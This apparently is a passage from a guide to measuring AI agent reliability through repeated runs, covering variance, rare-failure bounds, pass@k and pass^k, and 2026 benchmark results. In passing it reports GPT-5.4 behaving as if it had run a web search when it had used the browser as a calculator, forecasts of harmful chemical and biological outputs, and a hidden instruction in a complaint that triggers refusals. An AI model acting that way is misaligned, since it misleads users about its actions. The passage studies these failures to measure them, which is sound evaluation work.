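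Most of these studies graded the non-native or dialect text itself. The grocer's grader judges the assistant's reply, so the effect may be smaller. The tester can reduce it further by giving the grader a neutral statement of the facts in place of the customer's message. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts a model grader's confidence until it matches human preferences within each group, which requires human verdicts from every group.

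When failures are rare, it may take less work for people to reread every run that the grader fails. With 1,000 runs per group, they would reread about 93 from first-language customers and 140 from second-language customers. Removing the false fails leaves a measured failure rate of 4.5% in both groups. The reviewers should not know which group a run came from. They also need to read a random sample of passed runs from each group, in case the grader misses more real failures in one of them.

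## Choosing how many cases and how many runs

Once the grader works, the tester has to decide how many complaints to write and how many times to send each one. More cases and more runs both make the measured success rate more precise, but they reduce different sources of error. A tester who treats repeated runs as new cases can report a margin of error that is a third of its true size.

### Where the error comes from

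Suppose the tester draws *M* complaints at random from those the grocer receives and runs each one *N* times. Case *i* has a true success rate *ρᵢ*, which nobody can observe directly. Score a successful run as 1 and a failed run as 0. The score is 1 − *ρᵢ* above the true rate with probability *ρᵢ*, and *ρᵢ* below it with probability 1 − *ρᵢ*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true rate, is therefore

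*ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*)² + (1 − *ρᵢ*)*ρᵢ*² = *ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*)

Averaging *N* independent runs divides this by *N*. Let *w* be the average of *ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*) over all the complaints the grocer might receive. This is the within-case variance, and *N* runs shrink it to *w*/*N*. The between-case variance, *τ*², is the variance of the true rates themselves. It adds to the error because the tester may happen to draw easy complaints or hard ones, and sending the same complaints again doesn't change which ones the tester drew. Averaging over *M* independently drawn cases divides both parts by *M*:

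variance of the average success rate = (*τ*² + *w*/*N*) ÷ *M*

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the same formula for language-model benchmarks, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive it for agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

Suppose two assistants like A and B in the opening example both succeed 80% of the time and are tested on 200 cases. A has a 0.8 probability of success on each case, so *τ*² is 0 and *w* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. B always succeeds on 80% of cases and never succeeds on the rest, so *w* is 0 and *τ*² is 0.16. With one run per case, both have a standard error of √(0.16 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Ten runs per case reduce A's standard error to 0.9 points but leave B's at 2.8.

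With one run per case, the two assistants had to have the same standard error, because *τ*² + *w* equals *μ*(1 − *μ*) for any mix of cases, where *μ* is the average success rate. A tester who runs every case once therefore gets a correct standard error but can't tell which kind of assistant they have.

### These cases, or cases like them

B's standard error of 2.8 points measures how well the 200 complaints represent other complaints. If the tester only wants to know how B does on these 200, the standard error is zero, because one run of each case gives the exact result. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, as AI 800-3, centres on this distinction. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar questions *generalized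 accuracy*. For benchmark accuracy, *τ*² drops out of the formula.

| Assistant and runs per case | Standard error, these 200 cases | Standard error, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| A, one run | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| A, ten runs | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| B, one run | 0 | 2.8 points |
| B, ten runs | 0 | 2.8 points |

Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers a fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions. They usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly on a fixed benchmark when the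 evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions.

The tester should normally report the error for new cases, because the grocer's customers will send new complaints next month. When the tester resends the same reference prompts to check whether the assistant has changed since March, the error for the fixed set is the right one to use.

The formula for new cases assumes that the tester drew the cases independently from the population they want to describe. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this assumption is about how the tester built the test, and that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A tester who invents 200 complaints has not drawn them from a well-defined population. If they make the 200 by rewording 20 originals, the number of independent cases is closer to 20.

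Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

where *p* is the probability of success and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Fitting it to all the results at once gives an estimate of every question's difficulty, as well as the between-question and within-question variance. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower.

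NIST's example of the variance split shows a contrast like the one between A and B in real results. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

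The narrower intervals depend on the model's extra assumptions, though the fitted model offers some ways to check them. Answers from 22 systems to the same questions also give much more information about difficulty than answers from a single assistant. For one assistant and a few hundred cases, the plain average is probably good enough.

Mixed models are more useful when there are more sources of variation to separate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and nine benchmarks. It separately estimates how much results depend on the choice of benchmark and on how well a model suits a particular scaffold. Adding tasks to one benchmark does not reduce the uncertainty from having chosen that benchmark.

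### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 182

A tester who runs 100 cases ten times has 1,000 results, and it is tempting to put 1,000 into the usual formula for a standard error. But runs of the same case tend to agree, so each one adds less information than a new case would. The *intraclass correlation* measures this. It is the share of the total variance that lies between cases, *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *w*), and it also equals the correlation between two runs of the same case. It is 0 for assistant A and 1 for assistant B. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of independent results that the runs are worth:

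effective number = *MN* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × intraclass correlation]

With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, running 100 cases 10 times each gives an effective sample size of 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182. Even unlimited runs of the same 100 cases would raise it to only 200.

Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the mistake in a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. The 95% interval should have run from about 34% to 63%, instead of 43% to 53%. A tester can avoid the error by computing each case's success rate, taking the standard deviation of those *M* rates, and dividing it by √*M*.

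An intraclass correlation near 0.5 is realistic for at least some agents. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran the full set ten times with each of the 12 combinations. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the sweep, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. One combination averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This implies that *w* is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, which is half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23.

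Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. One agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Another agent, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0, and its scores varied just as much.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many sweeps each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them at the 5% significance level. The number is about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 sweeps for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. These numbers are for comparing the agents on the same 500 tasks. A claim about other software would also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

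Repeated runs can change rankings even when they barely improve precision. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. Going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%. But in 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run put at least one pair of models in the opposite order to the majority result of three runs. A second run removed about 83% of these reversals. Using three runs instead of one did not change which models differed significantly, so the reversed pairs were probably too close to rank. *ReasonBENCH*, which covers six benchmarks, also reports that variation between runs is often large enough to change rankings.

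### Dividing the budget

A small pilot can show how much repetition is worthwhile. If the tester runs each pilot case twice, the two runs of case *i* disagree with probability 2*ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*), so half the share of cases whose runs disagree estimates *w*. Suppose the assistant succeeds 80% of the time and the two runs disagree in 16% of cases. Then *w* is 0.08, the total variance is 0.16, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5.

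The table shows how many cases and runs a test of this assistant would need for a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points on new cases. The last column assumes that writing and checking a case costs as much as 25 runs.

| Runs per case | Cases needed | Total runs | Total cost, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 | 17,758 |
| 2 | 513 | 1,026 | 13,851 |
| 5 | 410 | 2,050 | 12,300 |
| 10 | 376 | 3,760 | 13,160 |

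If new cases cost nothing, one run of each is the most efficient choice. Otherwise the cheapest number of runs per case is

*N* = √[(cost of a case ÷ cost of a run) × (*w* ÷ *τ*²)]

which gives √25 = 5 here. For an assistant like B it gives zero, so in practice the tester would run each case once and spend the rest of the money on new cases.

Repeating runs makes the average more precise and also lets a tester measure consistency. Checking whether individual customers get the same answer twice takes at least two runs per case, and estimating pass^*k* without extrapolating takes at least *k*. Comparing groups also takes more cases, because each group's failure rate has its own error.

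### When no failure appears

If every run succeeds, the method above gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not mean the true success rate is 100%. The tester should ask instead how high the failure rate could be without a failure having appeared. If each run fails with probability *f*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this 5%:

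*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the number of runs needed by more than half.

| Failures observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
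|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

These bounds require independent runs on inputs drawn from real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) takes this condition from industrial safety engineering, where the probability of failure on demand is the chance of failing on a random next demand from a stated pattern of use. A bound that holds for one grocer's customers may not hold for another's. If the 300 runs are clustered, with 30 cases run ten times each, and the assistant always fails or always succeeds on a given case, the tester has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%.

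The grader's errors also limit how rare a failure the tester can measure. A grader that wrongly fails only one good run in 1,000 will fail about 30 out of 30,000 good runs, and people will have to reread those runs.

OpenAI has tried to measure rare misbehaviour at this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved to forecast the rates after release. Most of these forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming each rate would be unchanged from the previous model.

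The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. A larger sample would not have corrected for those differences. Even a large test can also miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million.

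An outside tester can use part of this method to make rough estimates based on what people really asked. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Testing where failures are likely

The tester can save runs by concentrating on cases that are likely to fail, then weighting the results by how common those cases are. Suppose 1% of complaints concern two orders at once, and the assistant fails 5% of these. A random sample of 300 complaints would include about three of them. A tester who runs 300 two-order complaints will see about 15 failures, and can multiply 5% by 1% to find that these complaints add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 99% of complaints still need a test. If the tester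 runs 300 of those without a failure, their failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would add about 20 times as much to the overall rate as the two-order complaints do.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for inputs on which the model fails. It repeatedly shifts the sampling towards those inputs, then weights the results to match the original mix. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, it reports relative standard errors of about 1%. The method needs fewer samples because failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input, and the reduction is smaller when they are spread out.

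In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only prompts and replies. At each stage, they score each reply's severity, keep the prompts with the most severe replies, and generate variations that produce replies at least as severe. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, a behaviour seen in a fifth of the prompts after three stages has an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they say the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

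Other methods need more than black-box access. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, samples replies from them, and reweights those replies to match the original model. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 for a given prompt from 500 samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also relies on a second, altered model. A commenter on that post argues that the altered model may raise the probability of one insult and not another, so the forecast would miss the insults that the original model uses.

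### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that the test was too small to find. They reason that cases differ in how close they come to failing, even when none has failed yet. They estimate each case's failure rate *p*, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the scores of the ten worst cases against the logarithm of the share of cases that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the worst case in a much larger set.

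Suppose that among 1,000 complaints, the worst has a failure rate of 1% and the tenth worst 0.1%. The value of −ln *p* is 4.6 for the worst and 6.9 for the tenth worst, so making the set ten times larger multiplies the worst complaint's −ln *p* by about two thirds. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 complaints will have a failure rate of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. These forecasts are only for the single worst complaint, and the average failure rate may still be tiny.

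Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

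Most of these experiments read the probability of a particular output directly from the model, which a black-box tester can't do. Jones and colleagues also estimated each failure rate from repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran each request 100 times, or 500 times for substances where fewer than ten requests had produced any harmful output. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. But fitting the line requires a failure rate above zero for each of the ten worst cases, which can take many runs when failures are rare. In the complaints example, 100 runs of the tenth-worst case would produce no failures 90% of the time. Running 1,000 cases 100 times each also takes 100,000 runs, over three times as many as the simple test for a rate of one in 10,000. The tester can reduce the number of runs by dropping cases that clearly won't be among the worst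 ten.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a later, less favourable test of the forecast. It used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper traces the error to three sources. Chance in the sample usually makes the forecast too high, and curvature in the supposedly straight line can push it either way. The third source, a rare kind of input that is missing from the test but present in deployment, always pushes the forecast down. If one complaint in 5,000 contains a hidden instruction that makes the assistant refuse, 1,000 ordinary complaints probably won't include one, and their near misses provide no information about it.

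Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In an artificial password-guessing game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. Testers can use this method only if they are able to train the model.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) reports that adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape of the distribution of its most toxic replies in a test with 2,000 prompts. The apparent effect was 30 times smaller with 30,000 prompts. The small test had only 100 replies in the top 5%, yet the statistical check on the fit had passed. Separately, the scoring tool distorted the estimated shape because its scores cannot exceed 1 and very toxic replies piled up just below that limit.

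Extrapolation is therefore more useful to an outside tester as a warning than as reassurance. A forecast that the model will fail 13% of the time on the worst complaint in 100,000 is a good reason to test more complaints like the current worst ones, but a low forecast is not a substitute for 30,000 runs without a failure.

### Stopping early

Testing costs money, so testers like to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. They can safely stop for a reason unrelated to the results, such as running out of budget, but stopping when the results look good can make the assistant look more reliable than it is. In an extreme case, the tester restarts the count after every failure until 300 runs in a row succeed. An assistant with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing any one stretch of 300 runs, so with enough restarts it will eventually pass.

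Extending a test even once after a failure makes it easier for an unreliable assistant to pass. For example, a tester plans 300 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs because the table allows one failure at that size. Each plan on its own has about a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true failure rate is 1%. With the extension, the chance rises to 7.5% because the assistant can pass under either plan.

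A tester who wants to look at the results after every run can keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose they want to show that the failure rate is below 1% for an assistant they expect to fail about 0.2% of the time. They multiply the score by 0.998 ÷ 0.99 after each success and by 0.002 ÷ 0.01 after each failure, and they stop and declare a pass when it reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. With no failures, the assistant passes after 373 successes, 74 more than the fixed plan of 299. The extra runs allow the tester to continue after a failure, and each failure adds 200 to the number of successes required. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not shown", not a fail.

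Stopping early also distorts the estimated failure rate. If the tester stops at the first failure and divides 1 by the number of runs, the estimate for an assistant that fails 10% of the time will average 26%. The tester can get an unbiased estimate by deciding in advance to stop at the *r*-th failure, where *r* is at least 2, and calculating the rate as (*r* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the total number of runs.

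Whether a case gets extra runs must not depend on its earlier results. Suppose the tester reruns only the failed cases and counts a success on the second attempt as a pass. Assistant A's measured success rate will rise from 80% to 96% although the assistant hasn't changed. The tester can rerun a suspicious failure to investigate it, but should leave the new runs out of the count.

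## Summarising repeated success and failure

After the runs, the tester has *c* successes in *n* runs for each case. The average of *c*/*n* over the cases is the success rate, which can be 80% both for an assistant whose failures are spread over all cases and for one that fails the same 20% of cases every time. To tell the two apart, the tester needs measures that use the repeated runs of each case.

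### At least one success, or all of them

*pass^k*, as before, is the probability that all *k* runs of a case succeed. Its counterpart *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. If a case has a true success rate of *ρ* and its runs are independent,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *ρ*ᵏ

The tester doesn't know *ρ* and has to estimate both from the counts. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, which is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. The estimates for one case are

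pass@*k*: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k*: C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

The pass@*k* estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the pass^*k* estimate is the share that contain only successes. The tester calculates each estimate for every case and averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu trace the pass@*k* estimator to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^*k* to τ-bench, the customer-service test.

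| Assistant | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

pass@*k* fits work where someone can check the results cheaply and keep a good one. A programmer who can run tests on five versions of a function needs only one that works, and A would almost always supply it. The same measure fits misuse, because a person trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot needs it only once. pass^*k* fits a system whose every run takes effect without review, such as one that decides refunds. A customer who is wrongly refused may not know that asking again would help.

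Both measures describe repeats of the same case. If five customers send identical complaints, the chance that all five get their refunds is 33% with A and, averaged over complaints, 80% with B. If the five send different complaints drawn at random, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%, with either assistant. B's pass^5 is higher because its failures all fall on the same complaints, not because it serves more customers. This also makes the failures easier for the grocer to find and fix.

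Using both measures can also show what an update changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. Its success rate rose clearly and its pass^*k* estimates also rose, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time.

### Why 8 successes in 10 can give 2%

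Suppose the assistant succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one complaint, and the tester wants pass^8. The estimator gives C(8, 8) ÷ C(10, 8) = 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The estimator uses sets of eight different runs. Ten runs contain 45 such sets, and only one excludes both failures. The power formula in effect draws eight runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. Milletarì and Kundu show that this makes the formula's result too high on average. The eighth power curves upwards, so overestimating the success rate raises the result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

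The table shows what both formulas give if the true success rate is 80%, which makes the true pass^8 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this count | Estimator | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average result | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The estimator is right on average, but its standard deviation for a single case is 30 percentage points. One more success would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%. Averaging over 200 cases like this one reduces the standard deviation to about 2 points, while the power formula stays 12 points too high however many cases there are. For a single case, it is better to report "8 of 10" and use pass^8 only for the test set as a whole.

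Some published results use the power formula anyway. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in customer service and office support. They chose the power formula because the estimator gives zero to every task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't separate weak models on hard tasks. The choice makes a noticeable difference for Kimi-K3, which has a reported pass^20 of 17.6% but passed all 20 runs on only 68 tasks, or 13.4%. The reported figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, equals its share of tasks with 20 passes, so it appears to come from the estimator instead. The number of tasks passed in all 20 runs is therefore a safer basis for comparing the models.

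Another mistake is to raise the overall success rate to the power *k*. For assistant B this gives a pass^5 of 32.8% instead of 80%. The true pass^*k* is never lower than this calculated value, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the size of the gap to show how strongly runs depend on conditions they share. For B the shared condition is the difficulty of the case. It can also be temporary, such as the state of a cache, so ten runs sent within a minute may agree more than ten runs spread over a week.

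The tester should also choose a *k* well below *n*. If the two are equal, each case counts as either 0 or 1, and a single case can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the Gemini agent was ahead of the Grok agent on pass^2 (24% to 16%) and pass^4 (13% to 6%), but behind on pass^8 (0% to 4%), a difference of one task.

### A score for consistency alone

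pass^*k* goes up when a system becomes steadier and also when it simply succeeds more often. To measure steadiness separately, Rabanser and colleagues use an outcome-consistency score. If *p* is a case's observed success rate, the score is the average over all cases of

(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 for a case that always succeeds and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Assistant A scores 0.6², or 0.36, and assistant B scores 1.

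A case that always fails also scores 1, because (−1)² = 1. An assistant that refused every valid refund would therefore get a perfect score, and one that granted 20% of them at random would match assistant A. The score is meant to be independent of how capable the system is, so it is misleading without the success rate next to it. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

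The score comes out too high when there are few runs. With five runs per case, an assistant that decides by tossing a coin will average 0.2 instead of 0, and assistant A will average 0.49 instead of 0.36. The bias is largest for the most erratic systems, so differences between systems look smaller than they are. A tester can remove the bias by subtracting 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1) from each case's score. The result equals twice the share of matching pairs of runs, minus 1. For the spoiled-fish complaint, where 7 of 10 runs succeeded and 53% of pairs matched, the corrected score is 0.07, close to the 0 expected from a coin toss.

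### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues presented their study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. Each agent ran each task five times, and the researchers added runs with reworded instructions, deliberate faults and changed data formats. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

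| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions use other words |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and success rate; higher confidence on successes than on failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
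| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the breaches |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Over 24 months of releases it improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied a lot between runs. Many agents did worse on reworded tasks. Confidence matched success noticeably better in recent models, but on GAIA the agents became no better at identifying their own wrong answers.

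Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives a weak model full marks for consistency on the many tasks it fails every time. If an agent improves from 10% to 90% on every task, its outcome consistency starts at 0.64, falls to zero at 50%, and returns to 0.64. The score can therefore be the same before and after a large rise in pass^*k*. But outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so this can't be the whole reason for the slow progress.

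The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and 26 tasks is a small number. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, and another might have produced a different profile. A language model judged the safety breaches. The choice of measures and their weights is subjective. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which may make agents look steadier than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. Readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so scores quoted from that version may be wrong.

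### Repeated runs of agents in 2026

Thinkingbox, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, includes some newer models. An agent passes a run only if it leaves the company's database in the right state, with no missing or extra changes.

| Model | Success rate | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
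| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once but few of them every time, much like assistant A. Astra is closer to assistant B, with the same outcome in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, compared with 29% for OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6-sol. Astra was much more consistent than GPT-5.6-sol even though it succeeded slightly less often, which suggests that consistency can change a great deal between models without a gain in accuracy. Anthropic's models improved in both respects. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks in all 20 runs, and Opus 5 passed 241. These improvements are larger than the slow trend found by Rabanser and colleagues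 would suggest, but they come from one benchmark.

The agents may not have caused all of the failures. Li and colleagues count API errors and other system errors as failures, and requiring an agent to pass every run magnifies their effect. If 1% of runs had such an error, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. Another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time, so the 20 runs are not exact repeats. Two model judges audited 9,157 conversations and flagged at least one unsupported statement by the simulated customer in about 10% of them. People who reviewed a sample of the flagged statements agreed with only about half of the flags.

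Models show a similar drop on professional work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 45 tasks of the kind that junior auditors do, eight times each. The best model was correct in 69% of runs, but it got only 20 of the 45 tasks right in all eight runs. A run counted as correct only if it met every applicable criterion in a list of about ten, so one wrong figure was enough to fail it.

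In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, to look for the causes of such drops. An agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. The researchers first removed random sampling from three open-weight models by using temperature 0 and deterministic serving. pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still succeeded far more often in a single run than in all three runs, so random sampling explains only part of the problem.

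Unclear instructions also caused some of the failures. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61% to 67%. Testers should consider this before blaming the agent, because an agent that picks at random between two reasonable readings of a task will look unreliable if the grader accepts only one.

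To decide whether a change like this has really helped, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare the same tasks before and after it. They count the tasks that became fully reliable, *g*, and the tasks that stopped being so, *l*, and calculate

(*g* − *l*)² ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In McNemar's test, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If an update makes the grocer's assistant fully reliable on 30 more complaints but no longer fully reliable on 14 others, the result is (30 − 14)² ÷ (30 + 14), or 5.8, so the improvement is probably real. The test ignores partial progress, such as a rise from one success in three runs to two, so the researchers also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the success counts.

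Agents can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models three attempts at each of 97 tasks in industrial quality control. The agent had to check its data at each stage and stop or change course if a check failed. Depending on the model, agents solved between 23% and 37% of tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest pass@3, solving 36 tasks at least once, but it solved only 19 every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 at least once and 28 every time. On the 18 tasks where the correct response was to switch to a different analysis, 11 of the 13 models had no task that they solved every time, and the best model had two. Most of these failures recurred, so retrying would have helped little.

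Changing the instructions had a larger effect in some cases. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that justified stopping counted as completing the task, it decided correctly in 79% of the cases where it should not have continued, up from 23%. But it also stopped or went astray more often in cases where it should have continued, and its accuracy there fell from 82% to 67%. Under the strict grading rule, an agent fails if it runs a forbidden analysis, even if its final report omits the result. Experts who reviewed 32 such failures found that 15 of the reports had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative.

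### Whether more capable models make these measures redundant

Separate measures of reliability are needed while models still fail, because two models with the same accuracy can differ as A and B do, and users can put safeguards only around the failures that recur. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that developers should just make models more capable, and that these measures will become unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

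The success rate and the number of repeats limit how large such differences can be. For a given overall success rate, pass^*k* is lowest when all cases are equally likely to fail, as with assistant A, and highest when each case always succeeds or always fails, as with assistant B.

| Overall success rate | Possible range of pass^5 | Possible range of pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% to 80% | almost 0% to 80% |
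| 99% | 95% to 99% | 37% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% to 99.9% | 90% to 99.9% |

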